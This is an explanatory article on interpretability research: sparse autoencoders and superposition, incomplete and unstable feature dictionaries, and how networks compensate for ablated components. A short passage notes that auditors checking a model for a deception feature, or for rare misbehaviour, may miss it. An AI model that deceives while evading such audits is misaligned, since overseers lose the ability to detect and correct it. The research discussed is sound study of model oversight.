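$$f_1 \cdot x = a_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(a_2 + a_3).$$

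The second term is *interference*, the error that the other features cause by sharing the space. A later neuron can remove some of it by setting negative readings to zero, as many neurons do.

| Features active (strength 1) | $x$ | Readings for features 1, 2, 3 | After setting negatives to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
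| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one feature active, the reading is perfect. With two active, the right features are read at half their strength, and with all three active, they cancel out. Whether this interference is worth accepting depends on how often features are active together. If each is active on 1 percent of inputs, independently of the others, two or more coincide on only about 3 inputs in 10,000. A network that stored two features at right angles would have no interference but could not represent the third.

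Suppose the two dimensions are two neurons. Neuron 1 is high for feature 1 and low for features 2 and 3, so no single label fits it. Even in this tiny network, ablating one neuron doesn't isolate one feature, because setting neuron 1 to zero removes feature 1 and also reduces features 2 and 3 to three quarters of their strength.

Random directions tend to be closer to perpendicular in spaces with more dimensions. In $n$ dimensions, the dot product of two random directions is typically about $1/\sqrt{n}$ in size, which is 0.1 in 100 dimensions and 0.02 in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google. A network can therefore represent many features in nearly perpendicular directions if few of them are active at once.

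### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to work backwards from the activations to the feature directions and their strengths. It has two steps. An encoder computes a strength for each of perhaps tens of thousands of learned features, and a decoder adds up their directions to rebuild the activation:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

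ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction, and the full set of columns is the *dictionary*. Training adjusts all the weights to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on activity, weighted by $\lambda$. In practice every direction has length 1, since otherwise training could shrink the penalty just by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller.

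The penalty is needed because the reconstruction error alone doesn't determine which features are present. In the example with three features, equal amounts of all three cancel out, so $x = (1, 0)$ could be feature 1 at strength 1, or feature 1 at strength 1.5 with the other two at 0.5. Both reconstruct $x$ exactly, but the penalty is $\lambda$ for the first and $2.5\lambda$ for the second, so training favours the first.

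The penalty also makthe SAE underestimate feature strengths. If a single feature is present at strength 1, the SAE minimises $(1 - z)^2 + \lambda z$, which gives $z = 1 - \lambda/2$. Newer designs avoid this. A TopK SAE, for example, drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest strengths on each input. After training, a person or a language model labels each feature by reading the text on which it fires.

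None of this guarantees that the learned features are the ones the network itself uses. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, say the features would have to form a canonical set for that to be true, meaning that the set is complete, none of its units divides into smaller ones, and it is the only such set. The evidence on all three conditions is mostly unfavourable.

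### What the dictionary leaves out

A good current dictionary reconstructs most of an activation, but not all of it. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), a trained SAE for Gemma 2 2B explained about 85 percent of the variance with 160 features active at a time. The error shrinks slowly as dictionaries grow. In the GPT-2 dictionaries that Leask and colleagues trained, a 64-fold increase in size, from 768 features to 49,152, cut the squared error by a little more than half.

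Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that much of the error sparse autoencoders (SAEs) leave when reconstructing activations is structured rather than noise. Using published SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, they fitted a linear map that predicts an SAE's error from the original activation. The map explained between 15 and 72 percent of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. One would expect this simple linear structure if the SAE's dictionary were missing whole features. Large SAEs also tended to fail on the same tokens as small ones.

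The rest of the error, which no linear map could predict, is more worrying because in the middle layers it stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew, provided that the number of active features stayed the same. If that trend continues, bigger dictionaries alone will never remove it. When Engels and colleagues inserted each part of the error into the model's computation, both parts harmed next-token prediction in proportion to their size. Researchers who trace a prediction through features have to include this error as unlabelled terms.

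Newer work supports the idea that the predictable part consists of missing features. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs only on medical questions and answers. These explained 15 to 20 percent more of the variance than general-purpose SAEs of the same size, and a linear map could predict less of what remained. Presumably, a dictionary that doesn't have to cover cookery or computer code has room for specific medical concepts such as "infectious mononucleosis". But a general-purpose model would need a very large number of such dictionaries, and the nonlinear remainder would still be unexplained.

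Explained variance can also make a dictionary look more complete than it is. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known feature directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at once, and gave four kinds of SAE the right number of features and the right sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four SAEs explained about 71 percent of the variance. The TopK SAE recovered 43 percent of the true features, but the other three recovered only 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them the most common ones.

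This is a harsh test. With 20 random features active in 100 dimensions, the interference on each one is typically about 0.44, close to half the feature's own strength. A real model has far more dimensions. Still, the task was feasible when every feature was equally common, since the TopK SAE recovered 99.9 percent of them. In the same setting, the other three SAEs each explained about two thirds of the variance but found almost none of the true features.

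### Features that merge, split and go missing

The penalty that favours few active features also affects which features an SAE learns. Suppose a network represents "blue" and "square" as two perpendicular directions. On an image of a blue square, an SAE can use both features at strength 1, which gives a penalty of $2\lambda$. Or it can learn a single "blue square" feature, which gives the same reconstruction at a strength of $\sqrt{2}$ (about 1.41) and reduces the penalty to $1.41\lambda$. With three colours and three shapes, a large enough dictionary therefore tends to learn the nine combinations, although six features would cover them all.

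Leask and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. They trained a second SAE on the feature directions of a first SAE with 49,152 features, to see whether those directions were themselves sums of simpler ones. The feature for Albert Einstein split into pieces for scientists, famous people, Germany and a few others, such as words that start with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of the pieces, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

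The pieces accounted for 55 percent of the variance in the feature directions, which means many features are only partly combinations of pieces. Max Planck was also a famous German scientist, so whatever distinguishes Einstein from him may well be in the other 45 percent.

*Feature splitting* is a related effect, in which a broad feature in a small dictionary becomes several narrow ones in a larger dictionary. One well-known feature fired on base64, a way of writing data as text. A larger dictionary had three such features instead, one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded text. Some splits are useful, and a person could reasonably want either level of detail, so Leask and colleagues advise choosing a dictionary size to suit the task. But larger dictionaries also contain entirely new features. Of the 1,536 features in one dictionary, 657, including one for the phrase "make sure",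 had no close match in a dictionary half the size.

*Feature absorption* is a bigger problem for prediction, because it creates hidden exceptions to a label that otherwise looks right. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature that fires on most words starting with S but not on "short". The dictionary has a separate feature for "short" whose direction already includes some of "starts with S", and training penalizes using both. Someone who trusted the label would wrongly conclude that the model had not represented the first letter of "short". Researchers can catch such cases by training a simple classifier for the first letter on the same activations and looking for words where it responds and the feature doesn't, but only if they already know which concept to check.

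### Dictionaries from different training runs

If SAEs discovered the network's own features, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find mostly the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random initialization, then matched their features as closely as possible. They counted two features as shared if both the encoder and decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The SAEs shared 42 percent of their features for Pythia 160M, a small research model, and 30 percent for Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of 131,000 features.

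Some of the unshared features were meaningful. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted very accurately when it fired. The nearest match in the other dictionary had an unrelated label. Even with nine runs on the Pythia model, about 35 percent of the features in a given dictionary appeared in none of the other eight.

These percentages depend a good deal on how researchers train and match dictionaries. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) uses a stricter threshold of 0.9 and finds that the overlap between runs rises with training, reaching about 20 percent after 200 million activations. SAEs trained on only 12,288 distinct activations shared almost no features. Stopping training too soon therefore explains part of the disagreement, but it can't explain all of it, because Paulo and Belrose trained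 on 8 billion tokens.

The largest study of the problem is more encouraging. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each feature reappeared. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 percent of runs, but few features were near that average, since most reappeared in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none.

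Stable features more often stand for phrases, grammatical roles and broader meanings, while unstable ones tend to respond to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. Removing the stable features also did much more harm to both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions, even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features to compensate for their firing less often.

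The unstable features rarely came back individually, but together they occupied much the same region of the activation space in each run. Similarly, two people can describe the same flat surface using different pairs of axes, with no axis common to both pairs. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that SAEs often do this, learning different directions within a region that the network really does use.

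That is reassuring about the average input, but Zhou and colleagues' bed detector suggests that a feature with little effect on average prediction loss could still matter a great deal on a few inputs. An auditor looking for rare misbehaviour cares most about those inputs.

### The case for neurons and for better features

Researchers may have given up on neurons too early. Neurons have two properties that SAE features lack: everyone who examines the same model finds the same neurons, and together they account for an MLP layer's entire output. They are also not an arbitrary choice of axes, because the network applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately. However, a given neuron may not have a single, readable meaning.

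Recent results suggest that this is less of an obstacle than the superposition hypothesis led many people to expect. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues showed that automatic labels for when neurons fire have become accurate. Arora, Wu and colleagues found about 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, fewer than one in 2,000 of the model's neurons. No such small set would exist if the network had spread that behaviour evenly over its neurons. Researchers have even found single neurons that account for about half of a model's classification of statements as true or false.

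This evidence is limited because knowing when a neuron fires is not enough to predict the output, and subject-verb agreement is a narrow task. Neurons can be good units for understanding some behaviours while other behaviours are spread across too many neurons for anyone to follow one by one.

Tests of function that fail for single neurons can succeed for groups of neurons. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) reports on a model with regions that respond to faces, bodies, scenes or objects, as regions of the human brain do. Suppressing the most face-selective units impaired the model's recognition of faces, and activating the face region biased it towards perceiving faces whatever the image showed. The responses and the effects of suppression and activation all indicate that these units are involved in perceiving faces. But the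 model's designers gave it a brain-like layout, so ordinary models may not have such distinct regions.

Features may improve too, if researchers choose them by what they do as well as by when they are active. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) trains SAEs on how much each unit contributes to the output, instead of on its activation. In an image classifier, ablating the resulting features impaired the intended class more selectively than ablating ordinary SAE features did, most clearly in the later layers. Gerasimov and colleagues built a more stable dictionary by pooling features from many runs and keeping the ones that recurred most often. After a little more training, it explained about as much variance as an ordinary SAE. Other researchers decompose the weights instead of the activations.

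### If several dictionaries fit equally well

If two dictionaries reconstruct a layer equally well but have different features, neither can be the single correct list of the network's features. That alone doesn't mean the network can't be understood. A map with north and east axes and a map with axes along the local roads give every house different coordinates, but a walker can use either. Similarly, if two dictionaries cover the same region of activation space, anyone who knows how the later layers use that region can make the same predictions from either one. One dictionary may still give a much shorter explanation, which is a practical reason to prefer it.

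However, fitting equally well is not a demanding test. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with part of the dictionary fixed at random. In one version, each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with a random starting direction. These SAEs came close to fully trained ones on all the usual tests. They explained 79 percent of the variance (against 85 percent), scored 0.87 (against 0.90) on how well labels predicted when features fire, and did as well at making targeted edits (0.73 against 0.72).

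At a cosine similarity of 0.8, more than a third of each direction's squared length can still change, so these dictionaries were far from pure noise. But if a dictionary tied to random directions can pass the tests, passing them is poor evidence that the network uses the features. Better evidence would come from experiments for which two dictionaries imply different results, such as an ablation that should change the answer according to one dictionary but not the other. Researchers can run the experiment to find out which is wrong. If no experiment distinguishes the two, researchers can use whichever is more convenient.

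Another option, used in work that Barez and colleagues describe, is to retrain a language model together with its SAE and force the feature directions to be nearly perpendicular, so that each activation has only one description in terms of features. The explanation then applies to the retrained model, which is fine if people go on to use that model.

Claims that something is absent are harder to defend. Paulo and Belrose trace much of the interest in SAEs to the hope of listing every feature in a model, which would let people check, for instance, that it will never lie. That check requires a complete list, though not a unique one. An auditor who finds no deception feature in one dictionary can't rule out that another training run would have produced one. More runs would make such a miss less likely, but they would not recover the part of the activations that none of the dictionaries reconstructs.

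## Redundancy and compensation after ablation

Even a complete list of a network's units would not show how much each one matters. Researchers can test this by ablating a unit and measuring what changes, but the change can be small even when the unit was supplying a large part of the answer, because later parts of the network compensate for the ablation. Researchers call this *self-repair*. Despite the name, much of what they have found does not require a mechanism for detecting and repairing damage.

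### Measuring self-repair

A component's *total effect* is the change in the logit when a researcher ablates the component and lets everything after it respond. If no later component used the ablated one's output, and the final normalisation stayed the same, the logit would fall by exactly the component's direct effect. Self-repair is the departure from that:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

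where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the logit after ablation and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the component's own direct effect.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of an attention head with a direct effect of 0.5 on the logit of the correct next token. Replacing the head's output with its output on unrelated text reduces that effect to about zero, so the change in direct effect, $\Delta\text{DE}$, is −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, which means the rest of the network has made up for three fifths of the lost direct effect.

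The result can also be negative. The invented head from the earlier comparison of ablations had a direct effect of 8, but zero ablation lowered the logit by 12, so the result is −4. Later components depended on the head and did worse without it, which Rushing and Nanda call downstream breakage. Repair and breakage can happen together, and the formula gives only their sum. It also covers only what a component adds directly to a logit, so we learn little from it about heads such as the S-inhibition heads, which work mainly by changing what other heads do.

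### Four reasons for a small effect

Suppose the right name leads the wrong one by 5 logits, and one head directly supplies 3 of them. The table shows four possible results of ablating this head. The numbers are invented.

| What the rest of the network does | Lead before | Lead after | Self-repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive redundancy: a second head copies the same name, and nothing changes | 3 + 2 = 5 | 0 + 2 = 2 | 0 |
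| Backup: a later head begins to copy the name | 3 + 0 + 2 = 5 | 0 + 2.5 + 2 = 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Release of suppression: a later head stops subtracting | 3 − 2.5 + 4.5 = 5 | 0 − 0 + 4.5 = 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Rescaling: the final normalisation divides by less | 3 + 2 = 5 | (0 + 2) × 1.1 = 2.2 | 0.2 |

With passive redundancy, ablation doesn't change the number of right answers, but the logits show the full loss of 3. The logits can also stay the same if a later unit needs only one of two inputs, as with OR in the two-unit table. Backup and release of suppression both leave the lead unchanged, so researchers can't tell them apart by looking at the output. They have to compare what each later component contributes with and without the ablation.

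### Backup heads and suppressing heads in GPT-2 small

Researchers first saw self-repair in the indirect object circuit. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only about 5 percent, even though these heads supply much of the direct push towards "Mary". They traced part of the recovery to the eight backup heads taking over.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured this handover with their own set of prompts. Removing the name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, and the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. The initial 0.57 shows that the backups were already doing some copying in the intact model. To check that their increase mattered, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers again but held the backups at the outputs they had in the intact model. This lowered the logit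 difference by a further 0.57.

The negative name movers also contribute to the compensation. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains that these heads lower the score of whatever the model is about to predict if it appears earlier in the text. They attend to "Mary" because the name movers have already written "Mary" into the residual stream. When the researchers replaced the name movers' contribution to these heads' input with a version from sentences about three unrelated names, the heads attended almost equally to the two names, with a difference of 0.08 for one head and 0.0006 for the other. Ablating the name movers therefore removes what these heads suppress, and the suppression stops without any mechanism detecting the damage.

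### Whole layers and single heads in other models

GPT-2 small is a tiny model and the task is narrow, so McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues looked for the same thing in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model from DeepMind in *The Hydra Effect* (2023). They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For each prompt, they ablated one layer at a time by replacing its output with outputs from 15 other prompts, and measured every layer's direct effect on the model's most likely next token before and after.

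For most prompts and layers, a layer's total effect was smaller than its direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since ablation removes the layer's direct contribution and may also break later layers. In one example, ablating the attention layer at layer 18 made the one at layer 20 contribute much more than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Later MLP layers also suppressed the preferred token less than they had before the ablation.

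In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. Compensation was most predictable after ablation of the attention layer at layer 23 of 32, where the layer's direct effect on a prompt accounted for 92 percent of the variance in how much the later layers compensated. Almost all of the response to that ablation came from MLP layers that pushed the token down less. The attention layers contributed more when the ablated layer was earlier.

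Removing an entire attention layer is a drastic change, and factual prompts are a small part of the text a model processes. Rushing and Nanda therefore ablated single heads on general text, using a million tokens for several of the models. They found self-repair in many later-layer heads across the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families, but it was incomplete on average and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes the logit barely recovered, and sometimes it ended up higher than before the ablation. For one head in Pythia-410M with a substantial direct effect, the change in the logit had no clear relation to that effect. They concluded that no simple rule such as "later heads are 70 percent repaired" could hold, and that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

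Part of the repair comes from individual MLP neurons that Rushing and Nanda call *erasure neurons*. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit, and a later neuron that responds to the head's output subtracts 0.7. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3 and the self-repair is 0.7. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the last-layer neuron that contributed most to the repair restored a tenth of one head's direct effect in over 40 percent of the cases they examined.

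However, different prompts involve different erasure neurons. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16 percent of tokens. Around 40 percent of the last layer's neurons also made small adjustments, which partly cancelled out. A list of a head's backups compiled from one set of prompts may therefore be wrong for another set.

### Repair by normalisation

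In the Pythia models, the last MLP layer runs in parallel with the last attention layer, so only the final normalisation comes after them. Heads in that attention layer still showed self-repair, so the normalisation must be responsible.

To see how, leave out the constant term and write the logit as $u \cdot h / \sigma$. Here $h$ is the final residual stream, $u$ is the token's vector and $\sigma$ is the number the normalisation divides by. Ablating a last-layer head changes the stream to $h + \Delta h$ and the divisor to $\sigma'$. The new logit is

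$$\frac{u \cdot (h + \Delta h)}{\sigma'} = \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\left(\frac{u \cdot h}{\sigma} + \frac{u \cdot \Delta h}{\sigma}\right) = \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,(\text{logit} + \Delta\text{DE}).$$

Subtracting the old logit gives Rushing and Nanda's formula:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

If the divisor doesn't change, the first term is zero and the logit falls by the full direct effect. If the divisor shrinks, everything left in the stream is scaled up. For a logit of 15, a direct effect of 0.5 and a ratio $\sigma/\sigma'$ of 1.02, the change is 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, and the self-repair is 0.29. A 2 percent change in the divisor therefore nearly reproduces the example of a head whose ablation lowers the logit by 0.2 instead of 0.5. With a ratio of 1.05, the logit would rise by about 0.2.

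Some of this repair doesn't affect the model's choice, because rescaling also raises the logits of rival tokens, and probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If the closest rival has a logit of 5, the 2 percent change raises it by 0.1, so the right token's lead grows by 0.2, although its own logit rises by 0.3.

The divisor usually shrinks because a head that strongly supports the right token tends to write in a direction the stream already points in, so removing its output shortens the stream. Rushing and Nanda checked this for one head in Pythia-160M, on the 2 percent of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The divisor shrank on 91 percent of those tokens under resample ablation, 99 percent under mean ablation and all of them under zero ablation.

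Across many layers and models, they estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30 percent of a head's direct effect. This figure is rough because they again used only the top 2 percent of tokens and capped each token's share between 0 and 100 percent, as the uncapped shares were too extreme to average. They add that, with the cap, about the same average could arise if rescaling exceeded the head's whole direct effect in 30 percent of cases and did little in the others.

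### An exact account of the repair

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, add up the mechanisms so that nothing is left over. They ablate the heads that retrieve the right name in indirect object prompts and split the outcome as

$$H = D - R - B - N.$$

$D$ is the direct contribution that the ablated heads lose, and $H$ is the loss that reaches the output. $R$ is the release of suppression, $B$ is the net change in all other heads and MLP layers, and $N$ is the effect of the final normalisation. Ablating the top ten retrieval heads in GPT-2 XL produced a repair of 0.97 logits. The suppressing heads accounted for 0.32 and the other components for 0.51, which leaves about 0.14 for normalisation.

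They then compared six Pythia models of different sizes, all trained on the same text in the same order. In each, they ablated enough heads to remove 0.5 logits of direct contribution. In the model with 410 million parameters, the repair was about 0.55 logits, so the right name ended up slightly further ahead than before. In the model with 12 billion parameters, 0.38 of the 0.5 logits was still missing at the output. The smaller model's suppressing heads normally subtract about 1.1 logits and the larger model's only 0.2, so the larger model has much less suppression to release. Its other attention heads also responded far less than the smaller model's.

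This is encouraging for ablation studies of large models, since it suggests that the effects they measure are closer to direct effects. But McGrath and colleagues found strong compensation when they ablated whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter model on factual prompts, so the trend may not hold for other tasks.

Gupta and colleagues also found compensation without ablation, when they rounded the weights of ten retrieval heads in Pythia-410M to 4 bits using a deliberately crude method. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the output fell by only 0.54. Engineers round weights in a similar way to make models cheaper to run, so the effect is relevant in practice.

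### Compensation as a standing counterweight

An ablation compares a network only with and without a component, so it can't show whether a later unit switched on when the component was removed or had been responding in proportion to the component's signal all along. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue for the second possibility, which they tested by varying the signal in steps.

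Researchers asked four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. They paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact it asserted, and measured how strongly the model favoured the correct verdict. In each model, they found a *core* of one or two neurons (one in Llama-3-8B) that accounted for much of the decision. Replacing the core's activation with its activation on the partner statement removed 53 to 57 percent of the models' lead for the correct verdict.

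Their main tool is a scale for how much of the core's signal remains. Let $m$ be the midpoint between a core neuron's activation on a statement and on its partner, and let $\Delta$ be the partner's value minus the statement's own. Setting the neuron to a value $v$ then gives the *dose*

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}.$$

A dose of 1 leaves the model intact, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the core its value for the opposite verdict.

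Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. Then $m$ is 4, and on the true statement $\Delta$ is −4. Zero ablation sets $v$ to 0, which is a dose of −2. This reverses and doubles the signal for "true" instead of removing it. On the false statement $\Delta$ is 4, so zero ablation gives a dose of +2, which doubles the signal for "false". Resample ablation gives +1 or −1, depending on whether the replacement comes from a true or a false statement. Ordinary ablations therefore apply doses that the researcher didn't choose and that vary from prompt to prompt. This could explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda saw.

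At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much another unit contributed to the verdict, by swapping that unit's value for its value on the partner statement. They found that the contribution roughly follows a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda.$$

The slope $\gamma$ measures how the unit responds to the core. A unit with a negative slope, called a *counterweight*, contributes less as the core's signal gets stronger, while a unit with a positive slope, called a *relay*, passes the signal on.

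One neuron in layer 38 of Gemma-2-9B, whose output is tied to the word "wrong", makes a contribution that fits the line −0.20 − 0.65λ, approximately, where λ is the dose of the core. In the intact model (λ = 1) it contributes −0.85, which opposes the correct verdict. It contributes −0.20 at the neutral dose (λ = 0) and +0.45 when the core is reversed (λ = −1). An ablation study would record this change as compensation, but the fitted line shows that the neuron responds against the core at every dose, and that this response is smaller when the core's signal is weaker.

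Of the 81 units tested after the core, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ±½ fairly well, explaining 65 to 91 percent of the variance depending on the model. Units whose input weights line up better with the core's output also tend to respond more strongly, which suggests that the connection existed before the intervention.

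They then repeated the experiment on the indirect object circuit, with two of the name movers as the core. Ten heads in the published circuit come late enough to respond. Seven of them followed the line, all with negative slopes. One of the negative name movers had by far the steepest slope, at −0.89, while the backup heads' slopes ranged from −0.13 to nearly zero.

A negative slope means only that a head contributes less when the name movers contribute more. Such a head can still support the right answer in the intact model, where Gong and colleagues found the backups already adding 0.57 logits. Backups and suppressors then differ in their baseline contributions but respond to the name movers in the same direction. This simplifies the explanation by removing the need for a mechanism that detects failure.

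The evidence has limits, some of which Ahmad and colleagues point out themselves:

- All four large models did one task with a one-word answer. The 81 units were not a random sample, because the researchers picked units whose output weights favour or disfavour words about truth and falsity. The ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays says nothing about networks in general.
- The held-out doses lie between the fitted ones, so almost any smooth curve would predict them. A slightly bent curve in fact did better than the line. The results show a gradual response, which counts against a sharp switch, but they don't single out a straight line.
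- Beyond a dose of −1 the response levels off and the line fails. For one name mover, mean ablation put 40 percent of prompt pairs outside the range where the law applies, so the law can't account for everything the earlier ablation studies saw.
- Two of the seven backups they tested showed no measurable response. Ahmad and colleagues accept that a unit could be inactive in the intact model and activate only under ablation, and that nothing in their results rules this out.

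Ahmad and colleagues also find that normalisation explains at most 4.5 percent of the change in the counterweights they checked. This is compatible with Rushing and Nanda's 30 percent because the two numbers measure different things. Rushing and Nanda removed a head's output, which tends to shorten the residual stream. Ahmad and colleagues replaced the core's output with one of the opposite kind, which needn't shorten the stream and sometimes lengthened it. Rushing and Nanda also measured a single logit, which is often large, so a small rescaling adds a lot to it, whereas Ahmad and colleagues measured a difference between logits, in which much of the rescaling cancels. Finally, the 30 percent is a share of the ablated head's direct effect, while the 4.5 percent is a share of the change in another unit's contribution.

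So both can be right, and Ahmad and colleagues agree that studies that delete components must control for normalisation. But rescaling multiplies by a positive number, which never changes a sign, so it can't explain why some counterweights switched from opposing the verdict to supporting it.

### Finding backups by ablating twice

If ablation hides backups, researchers need another way to find them. Gong and colleagues prove that some backups are impossible to find by examining components one at a time in the intact model. Let $q$ be 1 when the primary heads work and 0 when they don't, and let $a$ be the activity of a possible backup. Suppose the output is

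$$q + (1 - q)\,a.$$

While $q$ is 1, the backup's term is multiplied by zero. Ablating the backup or nudging its activity doesn't change the output, so its test results are identical to those of a head that does nothing. Once $q$ is 0, the output depends entirely on the backup.

Their method, *conditional co-ablation*, follows from this. The researcher first names a set of primary components, such as the three name movers. The method then measures the effect of ablating each other head twice, once in the intact model and once with the primary set already removed, and subtracts:

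$$\text{score} = \text{effect with the primary set removed} - \text{effect in the intact model}.$$

A backup head scores high because its importance grows after ablation, while a head that matters equally before and after scores zero, however important it is. Scoring all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B took six minutes on one GPU.

On the indirect object circuit, the method ranked a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94 percent of the time. The best score computed from the intact model alone reached 67 percent, and scores measured only after the removal reached at most 77 percent. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the method's figure dropped to 40 percent, which is worse than guessing. The method therefore responds to which heads are missing, not just to the model being disturbed. With the normalisation frozen, the method's figure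 rose to 98 percent, and the backups kept about 80 percent of their growth in importance, so rescaling contributed to that growth but was not its main cause.

The method works less well outside this well-studied circuit. Gong and colleagues ran twelve tests on four kinds of heads, comparing the method's scores with a separate measure of how much repair each head carried out. The correlation was positive in eleven of the tests, but the average correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, the heads it selected were always better replacements than random heads, but they were better than an obvious alternative, the model's next-strongest induction heads, in only five. The method also requires the primary components to be known already, and self-repair makes those components hard to identify.

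### Why networks compensate

Trained models aren't ablated in normal use, so it is surprising that they can compensate for it. Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause was dropout, a training method that switches off random units so that the network can't rely on any one of them. But DeepMind's Chinchilla model compensated even though it was trained without dropout. Dropout may still strengthen the effect. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that self-repair of one name mover grew steadily as GPT-2 small was trained further on the indirect object task, and suggests dropout as one possible reason.

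McGrath and colleagues offer a variant they call natural dropout. Training might occasionally break a component by accident, and a network with replacements for it would then perform better. They present this as a conjecture, and nobody seems to have observed such breakage during training.

Rushing and Nanda prefer the *iterative inference* hypothesis. On this view, the residual stream holds a draft of the prediction, and many layers reduce whatever error remains in it. A later head therefore does little when an earlier head has already removed the error it could reduce, but takes over if the earlier head is ablated. They have some evidence for this. The backup heads in GPT-2 small also copy names in ordinary text, without any ablation. These heads begin copying names on the indirect object task too when they are given the residual stream that the name movers normally receive. And when Rushing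 and Nanda added one head's output back into its own input in GPT-2 medium, the head wrote less, in proportion to how much they had added, as one would expect from Ahmad and colleagues' straight lines.

However, Rushing and Nanda note that previous token heads and induction heads don't seem to be repaired, so the hypothesis can't explain every case. Perhaps dedicated heads perform these basic tasks, or the tasks are too complicated for several layers to each perform.

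Gupta and colleagues measured the model's preference after each layer and found that, in the four smaller Pythia models, the right name's lead rises too high in the middle layers and then falls. They suggest that the suppressing heads exist to correct this overshoot. The overshoot and the suppression tended to grow and shrink together during training, which fits this explanation but doesn't establish that one causes the other. If they are right, this part of self-repair is a side effect of keeping predictions from becoming too confident. *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale* (2026) links the appearance of compensation in toy models to hierarchical structure in the training data.

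These explanations can all be partly true. In all but the two based on dropout, compensation is a by-product of how the model normally predicts text, so new models are likely to have some of it too.

### What a small ablation effect shows

If ablating a component barely changes the output, the network can do without that component on those inputs and with that replacement value. The component may still have contributed to the original output. The name movers supply much of the model's answer on indirect object prompts, yet removing all three reduces the logit difference by only 5 to 11 percent. An explanation of what produced the answer should identify the name movers, but preventing the answer requires removing the backups as well.

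Measuring a component's direct effect as well as its total effect resolves part of the ambiguity. A large direct effect with a small total effect suggests compensation. When both are small, the component may be irrelevant, or it may be a backup that hasn't been needed. Only a test with other components removed can distinguish these two cases. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) warns against confusing compensation with another problem, in which several different circuits each reproduce the intact model's behaviour.

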